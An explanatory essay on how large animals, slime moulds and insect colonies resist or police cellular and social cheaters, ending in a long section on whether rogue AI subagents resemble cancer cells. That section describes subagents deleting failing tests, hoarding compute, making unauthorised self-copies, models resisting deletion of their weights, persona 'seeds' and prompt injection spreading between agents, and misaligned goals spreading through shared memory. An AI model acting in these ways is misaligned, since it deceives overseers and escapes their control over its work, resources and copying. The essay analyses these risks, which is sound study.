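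Humans have one *TP53* gene, with a copy from each parent. African elephants have 19 extra versions of it, 14 of which could still produce a shortened p53 protein. In 2016 Michael Sulak, Vincent Lynch and colleagues tested what the extra versions do. *How elephants beat cancer* reports that elephant cells killed themselves at lower levels of DNA damage than other mammals' cells, that this response required the extra genes, and that adding the genes to mouse cells made them more sensitive to damage too.

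Elephants' extra p53 genes seem to strengthen the response to damage in a different way from normal p53. *The Role of TP53 in Adaptation and Evolution* reports that the extra versions don't switch on other genes as normal p53 does. The popular explanation that they are spares, so that a cancer would have to disable all of them, is therefore probably wrong. Besides killing themselves, elephant cells can stop dividing and repair the damage, according to *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses*.

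*Pervasive duplication of tumor suppressors in Afrotherians* found extra tumour-suppressing genes throughout the group of mammals that includes elephants and their much smaller relatives. Some of these defences may therefore have existed before elephants became large, and may have allowed them to evolve large bodies. Wensink (2016) argues more generally, in *Size, longevity and cancer*, that large animals are large because their cells resist cancer. If so, selection could still have favoured the defences, but not as a response to size.

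Bowhead whales can weigh 80 tonnes and live for more than 200 years. In 2025 Denis Firsanov, Vera Gorbunova and colleagues introduced cancer-causing changes into whale cells and found that they needed fewer changes than human cells to become cancerous, the opposite of what the team had expected. But the whale cells repaired broken DNA more accurately and more often, so they gained fewer mutations. Part of the reason is a protein called CIRBP, which the whales make in large amounts and which also improved repair in human cells. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, regard this repair capacity as a key contributor to the whales' long lives and resistance to cancer. The experiments help explain how whales could avoid cancer, but how often whales get it is less clear because few ever have a full post-mortem.

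Naked mole-rats are about the size of mice but can live for more than 30 years, and cancer seems to be rare in them, though they are not immune. For a long time researchers watched large colonies without finding a single cancer, and popular accounts called the animals immune. In 2016 Martha Delaney and colleagues described cancers in two zoo animals, and another group reported tumours in four more. In Butler and colleagues' analysis, the species still fell further below its predicted number of malignant tumours than any other bird or mammal.

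Researchers disagree about why naked mole-rats rarely get cancer. In 2013 Xiao Tian and colleagues reported that the animals' cells secrete an unusually long form of hyaluronan, a slippery sugar chain, into the surrounding matrix, and that the cells became cancerous more easily without it. In 2020 Fazal Hadi and colleagues turned naked mole-rat cells cancerous with a standard pair of oncogenes, without removing the hyaluronan. They suggested that the protection comes more from the immune system or the surrounding tissue than from the cells themselves.

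### The cost of defence and the problem of ageing

A cell that kills itself or stops dividing can't become a cancer, but it also can't renew tissue. In 2002 Stuart Tyner, Lawrence Donehower and colleagues described mice with an overactive form of p53. The mice had very few tumours, but they lost bone, muscle and fat early, and their lives were about a fifth shorter than those of normal mice. Another team gave mice extra copies of the p53 gene under normal control, and these mice resisted cancer and aged normally. A stronger defence can therefore be harmful, but the harm seems to depend a good deal on whether the defence is always on or only responds to damage.

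Nelson and Masel (2017), in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, argue that no defence could avoid the problem altogether. They give each cell two traits: vigour, which is how well it functions, and cooperation, which is how much of its effort goes to the body.

1. Mutations keep arising, and most of those that affect either trait reduce it.
2. If cells don't compete, sluggish cells stay where they are and accumulate, so the body ages.
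3. If cells do compete, vigorous ones replace sluggish ones, which slows ageing.
4. Cooperation takes effort that a cell could spend on dividing, so the same competition also favours cells that cooperate less.
5. More competition therefore means more cheaters, less competition means more failing cells, and no setting stops both.

Michaels and Mahadevan (2022), in *Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer*, turned this into a model that they could solve exactly. In its simplest version a cell is either vigorous or not and either cooperative or not. Let $f$ be the strength of competition and $k$ the cost of cooperation, as a share of a cell's growth. A vigorous cell then outgrows a sluggish one by $f(1-k)$ per unit of time, and a cheater outgrows a cooperator by $fk$. Cells lose vigour at rate $\mu_v$ and cooperation at rate $\mu_c$. If all cells start out healthy, the shares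 that are still vigorous and still cooperative at time $t$ are

$$p_v=\frac{f(1-k)-\mu_v}{f(1-k)-\mu_v e^{-(f(1-k)-\mu_v)t}} \qquad p_c=\frac{fk+\mu_c}{fk+\mu_c e^{(fk+\mu_c)t}}$$

and the share that is both is $p_v p_c$. With their example values ($k=0.3$, $\mu_v=0.001$, $\mu_c=0.00001$), the formulas give these results after 3,000 units of time.

| Strength of competition ($f$) | Vigorous | Cooperative | Both |
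|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 97% | 5% |
| 0.002 | 36% | 92% | 34% |
| 0.004 | 64% | 77% | 49% |
| 0.006 | 76% | 44% | 34% |
| 0.010 | 86% | 3% | 3% |

Without competition between cells, nearly all of them cooperate but are worn out, while strong competition leaves nearly all of them vigorous but cheating. An intermediate level of competition is best. Even then, cheaters eventually take over if the body lives long enough, so longer-lived animals do better with weaker competition. The trade-off disappears only if cooperating doesn't reduce a cell's vigor, because an uncooperative cell then has no advantage.

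The weak point of the argument is its assumption that competition is the body's only tool. Real tissues can remove failing cells without letting every cell compete for their places. A crypt limits competition to a few stem cells, and killer T cells can identify some mutants directly. Michaels and Mahadevan leave such controls out and say that a fuller model should include them. The controls depend on cells that also mutate and age, so adding them would probably delay the decline without preventing it. The model doesn't determine how long that delay could be, and bowhead whales already postpone the decline for two centuries.

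*Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition* models another way to prolong life, in which cells alternate between competing and cooperating. Flatworms that reproduce only by splitting seem not to deteriorate at all, at least over the decades that laboratories have kept them. Selection between organisms may explain this, since a worm full of failing or cheating cells would leave fewer descendants than healthier worms.

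### What a defence says about the cells it stops

The elephant's sensitive cells and the low mutation rates of long-lived mammals fit Michod and Roze's view that an organism needs adaptations against conflict between its cells. They fit Gardner's position equally well, since Gardner accepts that cancer can drive the evolution of defences without cancer cells being cheats. Animals can evolve defences against something that is not itself adapted to harm them, as bears did when they evolved thick fur against the cold.

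Some of the defences would be useful even if mutant cells never outgrew their neighbours. Accurate DNA repair, for example, also prevents mutations that make cells sluggish, so whales might have evolved it as much to avoid ageing as to avoid cancer. A defence whose only use is to remove the advantage a mutant cell gains by multiplying would be better evidence of conflict between cells and the body, but none of the three animals clearly has one.

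Ordinary tumours can't improve from one host to the next, so bowhead whales' DNA repair can be just as effective against tumours in each new generation. But a vaccine can stop working because the virus has evolved.

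## Cheaters and policing in slime moulds and insect colonies

Gardner's argument, as Okasha reads it, implies that comparing the body's defences against cancer with the ways social groups enforce cooperation is misleading, though many researchers make the comparison. *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* (Salzet, 2026) treats tumour suppressors, tissue structure and immune surveillance as enforcing a social contract between cells. Slime moulds and social insects provide a test of the comparison, because their cheaters, unlike ordinary tumours, can leave descendants that go on cheating.

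Gardner's theory predicts that a group will look designed for its own success only if something almost completely stops selection among its members. Gardner mentions that this could happen if the members are clones or if the group represses competition between them. Slime moulds depend mostly on clonality, and honeybees mostly on repression.

### A body made of separate cells

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is a soil amoeba that eats bacteria. When food runs out, the starving cells release a chemical that attracts others, and about 10,000 of them gather in a mound. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, the mound then stretches into a slug a few millimetres long, which crawls towards heat and light. When the slug stops, roughly the front fifth of its cells form a stalk and die. The rest flow up the stalk and become hardy spores,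 which spread more easily from above the ground.

An animal's cells all come from one egg, but the cells that group together in a slime mould may be unrelated. A lineage that avoids becoming part of the stalk breaks a shared rule and gains by leaving more spores than its partners.

Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007), in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, measured this with a mutant that lacks the gene *fbxA*. In mixtures with normal cells, the mutant's share of the spores was larger than its share of the starting cells, at every proportion they tested up to 75 per cent. Both strains grew equally fast while food lasted, so the mutant gained its advantage in the social stage. But groups with more mutants made fewer spores, and mutants on their own made few or none. From both effects, the researchers estimated that the mutant could spread only where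 relatedness was below about 0.25. For a rare mutant, relatedness is its average share of the groups it belongs to.

Relatedness in the wild is far higher. Gilbert and colleagues collected fruiting bodies (a stalk with its spores), mostly from deer dung, and found an average relatedness of 0.975. They also grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies, and every one developed normally.

Their calculation for cheaters in general shows what high relatedness can and can't do. Suppose a quarter of normal cells die in the stalk, so a normal cell has a ¾ chance of becoming a spore. A mutant that always avoids the stalk has a chance of 1 when it is among normal cells. Let $c$ be the share of mutants that end up in groups made only of their own kind, and let $k$ be the share of spores that such groups lose. The mutant spreads if

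$$\tfrac34\,c(1-k)+(1-c)>\tfrac34 \quad\text{or}\quad k<\frac{1-c}{3c}$$

In two surveys, 77 and 92 per cent of wild fruiting bodies contained a single clone. With those values of $c$, a cheater can spread only if it loses less than about 10 or 3 per cent of its spores when alone. High relatedness therefore keeps out the most damaging cheaters but not mild ones. Khare and Shaulsky (2010), in *Cheating by Exploitation of Developmental Prestalk Patterning in Dictyostelium discoideum*, describe a mild cheater. Cells without the gene *chtC* push normal partners into the stalk, yet develop well on their own. Field surveys have found abundant cheaters, though apparently none that has lost the ability to make a fruiting body.

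### What happens when relatedness is low

In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and colleagues tested whether damaging cheaters would evolve without such high relatedness. They started 24 lines, each from one cell. After each round of fruiting, they mixed about a million spores to start the next, so that new mutants always had normal cells to exploit. After 30 rounds, Strassmann reports, 18 of the 24 lines significantly cheated their ancestor. About a third of the clones could no longer make fruiting bodies alone. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* describes changes in the same receptor gene in separate low-relatedness lines. Separate cancers similarly acquire mutations in the same driver genes.

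The evidence from 2011 that high relatedness keeps such cheaters out is less direct. The team grew 90 more lines, repeatedly restarting each from a single amoeba picked at random, and never let them fruit, so selection couldn't remove mutants that had lost the ability. After almost a thousand generations, none of the lines had lost it. No losses in about 90,000 chances suggests a loss rate below roughly one in 30,000 per generation. The team calculated from this limit that a colony founded by one cell could go through at least 100 generations of division before cheaters threatened cooperation, while fewer than 60 doublings would produce as many cells as a blue whale has.

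This calculation is about whether cooperation survives from one colony to the next. A whale-sized colony could still contain cheaters, just as a human body can contain mutant clones even though it starts from one egg.

Neighbouring individuals of the fungus *Neurospora crassa* can fuse and share resources. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) directly compared how cooperation evolved in a variant that could fuse with others and one that couldn't. Cooperation stayed high in the lines that couldn't fuse but declined in every line that could, where spore yield fell about threefold on average. The decline was caused by mutants that invested less in the body of the fungus and did better when they fused with cooperators. *Does high relatedness promote cheaterfree multicellularity* reports a similar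 result in slime moulds, where changing only how clones grew and dispersed was enough to stop cheaters from spreading.

Low relatedness doesn't always favour cheating, though. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild slime mould strains. One strain took over all twelve populations at high relatedness and three strains predominated at low relatedness, but cheating didn't explain the difference.

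Damaging cheaters in slime moulds fail even without punishment, because they mostly end up with one another. An animal that starts from a single egg gets the same protection, as the worked example of mutants passing into offspring showed.

### Worker policing in honeybees

Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which normally develop into males. Whether they gain by doing so depends on how closely they are related to the males that the colony raises. A worker's relatedness is ½ to her own son and ¼ to a son of the queen. To another worker's son it averages

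$$\frac18+\frac1{4n}$$

where $n$ is the number of males the queen has mated with, if all father equal shares of the workers. With ten mates this comes to 0.15. Each worker would therefore do best by raising her own sons, but would rather raise the queen's sons than those of other workers.

Honeybee workers eat one another's eggs. In experiments that Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher published in 1989, workers removed roughly 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs within a day and left about half of the queen-laid ones. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. To police well, workers need a sign of a queen's egg that other workers can't copy. According to *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals*, an extensive search for this sign in honeybees had produced no conclusive answer.

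Relatedness may not be the main reason for policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts it with efficiency, the idea that workers police because unchecked egg-laying would make the colony less productive. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports evidence for efficiency, but *The evolution of competition and policing* cites wasp data in which policing was strongest where relatedness was lowest. Both could matter, but efficiency is the more relevant explanation for a body because its cells are nearly identical genetically.

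Some egg eating may not be policing. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* found that large colonies of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* destroy worker-laid eggs, while young colonies don't. But workers hardly ever lay while a queen is present, and even without one they take about 60 days to start. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that workers may just destroy any unfamiliar egg. Killer cells may not have evolved as a defence against cheating either.

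In honeybees, policing probably deters workers from laying eggs as well as removing the eggs they lay. If nearly all of a worker's eggs will die, she passes on more genes by helping to raise the queen's brood, so selection favours workers that don't lay. In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared honeybees with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers tried to lay in species where policing was more effective. This is a correlation across only ten species, and honeybee queens also produce pheromones that keep workers' ovaries inactive. But it fits the theory and would be hard to explain if policing only removed eggs.

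### The Cape honeybee

The Cape honeybee, a subspecies from the far south of South Africa, can avoid this limit. More than 99 per cent of the unfertilised eggs that its workers lay develop into females, compared with under 1 per cent in other honeybees, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*. A worker can therefore produce near-copies of herself that can also lay eggs.

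Since 1990, descendants of one such worker have been invading colonies of a neighbouring subspecies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* describes how the invaders activate their ovaries and give off a scent like a queen's. The host colony loses its queen, the invaders gradually take over, and the colony dies. This happens to thousands of colonies a year, and the clone has spread across about 275,000 square kilometres. Host colonies have some resistance and respond more strongly when invaders arrive repeatedly.

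The bee biologist Benjamin Oldroyd called the Cape honeybee a social cancer. Laplane and colleagues compare it more precisely to transmissible cancers, such as the venereal tumour of dogs. They suggest that a parasite closely related to its host can more easily "crack the code" of the host's defences. For example, the invaders produce a queen-like scent, much as tumour cells display PD-L1 to inhibit killer cells. But the Cape lineage is a poor model for an ordinary tumour, because the host colony's own workers have not changed.

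### Cheaters and policing in clonal ants

Some ants reproduce without mating, so their colonies are genetically more like a single body. *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, a Japanese ant, has no queens, and all its females normally both work and lay eggs. Some colonies also contain females that lay more eggs and do little work, which reduces their nestmates' success. In *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'*, Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2011) estimated that one lineage of these cheaters had lasted between 200 and 9,200 generations, although theory predicts that such a lineage should soon die out by ruining the colonies it lives in.

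The cheater lineage has survived by moving between colonies. *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus* describes colonies that include unrelated ants, which gives a cheater lineage new cooperators to exploit. However, Nakamura and Dobata (2025) report in *Discrimination against non-nestmates functions to exclude socially parasitic conspecifics* that the ants' hostility to outsiders helps keep out parasitic members of their own species.

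A lineage like this can start inside a clonal colony, much as the first Tasmanian devil facial tumour started inside one devil's body. Trible, Chandra and colleagues discovered a variant strain of the clonal raider ant in which females that would normally become workers develop queen-like traits (*A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites*, 2023). The variants need normal workers to survive, and they resemble parasitic ants that have lost their worker caste.

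Clonal raider ants also police one another. A colony alternates between laying eggs and caring for larvae, and signals from the larvae normally shut down the adults' ovaries. In 2013 Serafino Teseo and colleagues reported that nestmates attack and often kill ants whose ovaries stay active during the care phase. The ants are genetically almost identical, so kinship gives them no reason to favour one ant's offspring over another's. Policing probably benefits the colony by keeping its cycle synchronized.

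### How these cheaters compare with tumours

| Case | Relatedness | Can the cheater's lineage outlive the group? | Who polices | What policing does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tumour | Nearly 1 across the genome, but 0 to the germline at its driver mutations | No | Immune cells and neighbouring cells | Removes or contains |
| Slime mould cheater | 0.975 on average in wild groups | Yes, as spores | Mostly nobody | Does little, because cheaters fail when grouped together |
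| Laying honeybee worker | About 0.3 between workers | Yes, through sons | Other workers | Removes eggs and probably deters laying |
| Cape honeybee lineage | Low to the host colony | Yes, by invading other colonies | Host workers | Removes some invaders |
| *Pristomyrmex* cheater | High among clones, low in mixed colonies | Yes, by entering other colonies | Ants that reject outsiders | Keeps some cheaters out |
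| Raider ant with active ovaries in the wrong phase | Nearly 1 | Possibly, through daughters | Nestmates | Removes |

Gardner's argument correctly distinguishes tumours from laying honeybee workers. The police in a hive may be rivals of the workers they police, but immune cells have no such rivalry with tumour cells. Gardner points out that when a cell and its animal have the same interests, a macrophage (a scavenging immune cell) that swallows a bacterium can equally well be serving its own genetic interests or the animal's.

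The bigger difference is that policing can deter worker bees but not body cells. Every honeybee worker inherits the ability to lay eggs, and policing changes whether laying them is worthwhile. A body cell inherits genes that selection has shaped for restraint. It becomes a cheater when a mutation disrupts that restraint, and the threat of removal doesn't make such a mutation less likely.

But enforcement in some social groups differs from enforcement among honeybees. Raider ants kill nestmates that have stopped responding to a signal, even though police and offender share nearly all their genes. This resembles what the immune system does, except that the offending ant's daughters might outlive the colony. The comparison with social groups is reasonable if the group is clonal and the police just remove malfunctioning members. It is misleading if taken to mean that cells, like honeybee workers,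 refrain from cheating because they wouldn't benefit from it.

This difference affects how thorough a defence has to be. Removing 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs can be enough to make laying a poor strategy for a worker bee, but if a body destroys 98 per cent of a tumour, the remaining cells can grow back.

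## What would make a rogue AI subagent a cheater

A tumour can grow back from a few surviving cells because each of them divides and passes on whatever helped it survive. A rogue subagent might just finish its task badly and disappear, without copying itself or passing anything on. People who compare rogue subagents with cancer cells take roughly three positions on whether this difference matters.

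### Three positions on the parallel

The evolutionary position holds subagents to the standard that biologists apply to cells. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, gives the conditions for Darwinian evolution as reproduction, heritable variation and differences in reproductive success. For a group of agents, and with harm added, this comes to four requirements:

1. Members of the group differ from one another.
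2. A member's copies or successors inherit the difference.
3. The difference increases its carrier's own spread or share of resources.
4. The group as a whole suffers.

The requirement of harm is not part of the definition of a cheater, and it would exclude the *NOTCH1* clones in a healthy oesophagus. But people who worry about rogue subagents have something like a tumour in mind, so the comparison should include harm.

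The signalling position requires only that a part stops serving the goals of the whole, whether or not the part benefits or spreads. This is close to Levin's view that cancer cells have disconnected from the network that holds a tissue's larger goals. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the size of the largest goal a system can pursue. A single cell keeps its own chemistry steady over microns and minutes, while the connected cells of an axolotl salamander can restore a damaged organ.

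A subagent could miss the larger goal simply because no one told it. Suppose a coordinating agent tells a subagent to make a program's tests pass, without mentioning that customers will rely on the program. The subagent may delete the tests that fail. It gains nothing by this, and one more sentence in its instructions might have prevented it. *Cancer as a multi agent alignment failure*, a forum post, recommends the same kind of remedy for cancer cells, restoring their signals instead of destroying the cells.

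The signalling position is too broad. A subagent that misreads a file name has stopped serving the whole, and so has a pancreatic cell that stops making insulin, but neither is a cheater. Moreddu and Levin say today's computers are not subject to cancer-like breakdown because their parts lack significant goals. That seems less true of an AI agent, which can pursue a task over many steps, than of a circuit. Even so, the position explains why a subagent goes rogue better than it identifies which rogue subagents are cheaters.

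Sceptics argue from kinship that copies of one model, which have identical weights, have no separate interests to advance at each other's expense. If the weights contain a dangerous tendency, every copy has it, just as every cell of a person with Li-Fraumeni syndrome has the faulty *TP53* gene. If only one copy misbehaves, the cause must be something it has read, which is more like an infection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ. A sceptic would expect copies of one model to suffer mostly from miscoordination, and any failures to be shared by all the copies.

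A group can also do harm when none of its members is a cheater. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that groups of agents building a news recommendation system usually left out the hard-coded safeguards that single agents tended to include. A manager agent had split the job into parts, which changed the solutions the agents tried.

The sceptics are right about many failures, but kinship between copies does not rule out cheating. The cells of a body also start with identical genes, yet one mutation can set a cell's lineage against the germline and cause cancer. The parallel depends on whether something can do the same to one copy of a model. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an agent that makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or 18. Their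 answer depends on whether the copies share a goal. They do if all of them pursue a faster connection, but a goal that refers to the agent holding it, such as "I should keep running", is a different goal for each of the 18.

Context can apparently influence the kind of goal a model expresses. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tested this by giving models different descriptions of what they are. Models told that they consisted of their parameters and their tools rejected deletion of the parameters in 19 to 70 per cent of responses. In four of the five models, the share was higher when the description mentioned only the parameters. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions six ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, including around the weights, a single running instance, a character or a whole lineage. The models' responses are answers to questions, and a model might not act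 on them, but they count against the idea that shared weights determine a copy's interests.

### Weights, context and spawning

Comparisons between bodies and groups of agents usually match parts of one to parts of the other. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, matches the genome to a model's weights, the chemical marks that control gene expression to an agent's instructions and retrieved documents, and cell division to spawning a new agent. Banu claims only that the two kinds of system can share a formal description of their inputs and outputs, not that they work or fail in the same way.

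A model's weights are like a genome in healthy development: one genome produces both neurons and liver cells, and one set of weights can produce both a programming subagent and a reviewing subagent. The comparison fits cancer poorly, because cancer starts when the DNA of one cell changes. Subagents normally run from weights that don't change during a task, so nothing corresponds to a somatic mutation.

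Even if agents could alter their own weights, they might not evolve far. Hintze points out that if a model copies its weight file exactly, selection has no variation to act on. When Hintze let tiny models mutate their weights as they copied them, populations collapsed under harmful mutations, stopped mutating, or adapted a little and stalled. Most mutations broke the copying process, so selection favoured lower mutation rates. Unlike organisms, which can't copy their DNA perfectly, a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero.

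Heritable differences are more likely to be found in context. Two copies of a model can receive different documents, messages and instructions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a finding that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially alter a group's decision, even with identical models and prompts. Text can also pass from one generation to the next with its errors intact. In another of Hintze's experiments, each model wrote out a program that trained its successor to write the same program. Of 60 offspring over three generations, 43 were exact copies, and every change in the rest was fatal. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores. A mutation that turned "ever" into "evs." in a comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, and then to all 20 offspring of one of them.

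So context plays part of the role that DNA plays in a tumour. Banu calls the instructions given to different agents their "genomes" in one passage, although elsewhere the weights have that role. But context spreads differently from both DNA and gene expression. A liver cell passes its pattern of gene expression to its daughter cells but not to nearby blood cells, whereas an agent can send any part of its context to any agent it can reach.

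Spawning is the least secure of the three matches. When a cell divides, both daughters get its genome and much of its state. When a coordinating agent spawns a subagent, it can write new instructions from scratch, and the subagent it replaces may contribute nothing. Suppose a group replaces all its subagents every round, and a subagent that starts afresh goes rogue 1 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a rogue subagent gets twice as many successors as an ordinary one. Let $h$ be the share of successors that start with their predecessor's context and behave as it did, while the rest start afresh. If rogue subagents make up a share $x$ of one round, their share of the next is

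$$x' = h\,\frac{2x}{1+x} + (1-h)\times 0.01$$

| Successors that inherit context ($h$) | Rogue share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 25% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 75% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% |

If subagents pass no context to their successors, the rogue share stays at 1 per cent, however many successors rogue subagents get. If rogue subagents get twice as many successors as others, their share rises sharply only when more than about half of successors inherit context. Cell lineages lack this protection because daughter cells inherit nearly everything.

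Every cell in a body comes from an unbroken line of cells that divided. A coordinator, by contrast, creates a subagent to get some work done, whether or not earlier subagents left successors, so there is no general reason to expect subagents to be good at multiplying. They would become so only if a subagent's behaviour affected how many successors it had, and if those successors inherited the behaviour.

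Researchers who want agents to evolve have to build both conditions in. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent $i$ compares its payoff $\pi_i$ with that of a randomly chosen agent $j$ and adopts the other's "genotype" with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}$$

Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly they affect whether one agent copies another. If $\beta$ were 10, an agent would have about an 88 per cent chance of copying another that had earned 0.2 more. This copying represents users imitating one another's choice of assistant and instructions.

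*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) applies selection to agents' standing instructions and compares the results with a neutral version of the experiment. The comparison matters because language models may push a text in some direction each time they rewrite it, even if no version has an advantage. Counting silent mutations in human tissue serves much the same purpose.

### Four cases

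The requirements give different answers for different kinds of misbehaviour.

| Case | Do members differ? | Do successors inherit the difference? | Does the carrier gain? | Does the group suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a test | Perhaps, through context | Usually not | Often only a passing score | Yes |
| Hoarding shared computing | Yes | Usually not | Yes, in resources | Yes |
| Making unauthorised copies | Yes, if the cause is in the context | Yes, if the context is copied too | Yes | Yes, if resources are limited |
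| Text that agents copy to one another | The texts differ | Yes | The text spreads, but the agent may gain nothing | Depends on the text |

A subagent that games a test (reward hacking) breaks a rule, but a passing score alone gives it no advantage over other members. If it shuts down after reporting its score, it has gained neither resources nor successors, so "rule-breaker" describes it better than "cheater". It becomes a cheater if the coordinator rewards high scores with more computing power or more work. It comes closer to a cancer cell if the coordinator also starts new subagents from the contexts of the top scorers.

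Misbehaviour could also spread through training. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) describes a loop in which developers release a model, look for failures and train the next version against those they find, so undetected misbehaviour can survive. A habit of gaming tests could persist this way, but it would reach every copy of the next model at once, so no copy would gain an advantage over the others, as in the *Volvox* mutants. The sceptics correctly describe this as an inherited defect.

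Hoarding computing power is easier to call cheating, because other subagents can't use what one takes. Arbel and colleagues argue that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, because an AI can't run without computing power. They also expect AI-run companies that give resources to agents with other goals to fail. Those failures would be a kind of selection between groups.

A subagent that takes a large share of the computing isn't necessarily hoarding it. It might have the hardest task, just as a healthy cell that signals for more blood vessels may be short of oxygen. Even a subagent that is hoarding usually doesn't meet the inheritance requirement. It can leave the others short of computing while it runs, but the problem ends when it stops, unless it has used the computing to start subagents like itself.

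A subagent that makes unauthorised copies of itself comes closest to a tumour, because it increases its own spread and uses resources meant for others. But copies started from the weights alone would be the same as any other new subagent. They would have no particular tendency to copy themselves, since a tendency caused by the weights would appear in every member of the group. A line of copies can keep growing and taking resources from the others only if the tendency is in the context and the context is passed to each copy.

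When it does, all four requirements can be met, and "cheater" is the right word. Agents' contexts change as they work, so the copies would soon diverge. If they stayed identical, the line could be less dangerous than a cancer in one respect, because it would spread without improving, like a clone with one driver mutation that never acquires another. Hintze also describes, but did not test, a model that copies its weights and then trains the copy on an altered collection of texts. Hintze calls this Lamarckian because successors would inherit what their predecessors had acquired.

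Copies normally end when the group's task ends, just as a tumour dies with the body. They would escape that limit if they reached other computers, much as the dog tumour did by spreading to new dogs.

### Whether the replicator is the text or the agent

A piece of text can spread through a group without any agent copying itself. The best-known example so far, described in Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), involves chatbot characters that encouraged users to post "seeds" online. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out the same character in a new conversation, sometimes with a different model. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas. In the comments on that piece, Lopez reported 115 recorded cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

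*Persona Parasitology*, a later forum post, argues that the pattern of information is what reproduces and the character is "more like a symptom". If that is right, the character's apparent intentions are a poor guide to the danger. A character could sincerely favour peaceful cooperation while the text behind it harms its readers as it spreads. The post compares such text to a virus, or to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. Banu uses the prion comparison for prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction hidden in a document takes over an agent and then spreads to other agents through that agent's output.

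One way to identify the replicator is to look for what stays the same from copy to copy. If a seed written by one model brings out the same character in a model with different weights, then the text has persisted rather than the agent. One user reported this with models from several companies, though reasoning models tended to drop the character. But some commenters on *Persona Parasitology* thought that new cases had largely stopped after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model behind most of them. They suspected that the model's training had produced the character and that the seeds had little effect. The decline suggests that the text couldn't do much without a particular kind of model. The text could still be a replicator, since a virus that can infect only one species also disappears when that species does.

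In an ordinary tumour, a driver mutation spreads only when the cell carrying it divides, so the mutation and the cell succeed together. Text can spread from the agent that wrote it to agents that aren't descended from it, so it can succeed even when its writer doesn't. If text passes only from a subagent to the successors it spawns, it behaves like a mutation, and a subagent that gains from it can be a cheater. Text that spreads through messages or shared files behaves more like an infection. An agent that forwards a harmful instruction and gains nothing has at most broken a rule, which doesn't make it a cheater. The text isn't a cheater either, because it was never a member of the group.

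### The argument that "thought cancer" is inevitable

Some writers on AI forums argue that any large, long-running population of autonomous agents will eventually develop a "thought cancer". They usually picture robots that build other robots, but the argument also applies to software. Strange inputs, copying errors, long chains of reasoning or deliberate attacks will sometimes corrupt an agent's goals. Most corrupted agents will be harmless or easy to catch, but with enough agents, one will eventually escape notice. If it can make more agents or corrupt its neighbours, it will consume resources that the others need. Animals have not evolved a complete defence against cancer in hundreds of millions of years.

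Even if such corruption were rare, it would probably occur somewhere among enough agents. If each of a million agents had a one-in-a-million chance of it every day, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one case on any given day. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how the problem could grow from a model that behaves well almost all the time. On a rare occasion, one instance might write a note in shared memory urging later instances to pursue some goal of its own. Goals that involve influencing future instances are the most likely to produce such notes, so those goals would tend to become more common. Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example at the time.

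Hintze's experiments also show that selection among programs can ruin a population. In one, a sterile replicator that used almost no resources drove its whole population extinct. But Hintze had built that system to replicate, and most groups of agents are not built to do so.

The argument is weakest at the step from one corrupted agent to many. Healthy human tissue is full of mutant cells, and hardly any become cancers, so showing that corruption will occur somewhere isn't enough. To spread corruption, an agent must be able to create or convert other agents and pass the corruption on to them, and designers can often prevent one or the other. A corrupted blueprint is the route most like a mutation, but it is also the easiest to rule out, because a computer can check whether two files are identical. Animals still get cancer, but its apparent rarity in elephants and bowhead whales suggests that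 it doesn't have to be common.

Shared memory is harder to dismiss, because its usefulness depends on later agents inheriting what earlier ones wrote. A comment on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* replies that selection among written memories should be weaker and more benign than selection in training. The commenter thinks that if training hasn't produced a power-seeking model, memory is very unlikely to produce one. That is plausible for notes that spread by accident, but less reassuring if developers work hard to prevent bad goals in training and leave the memory unguarded.

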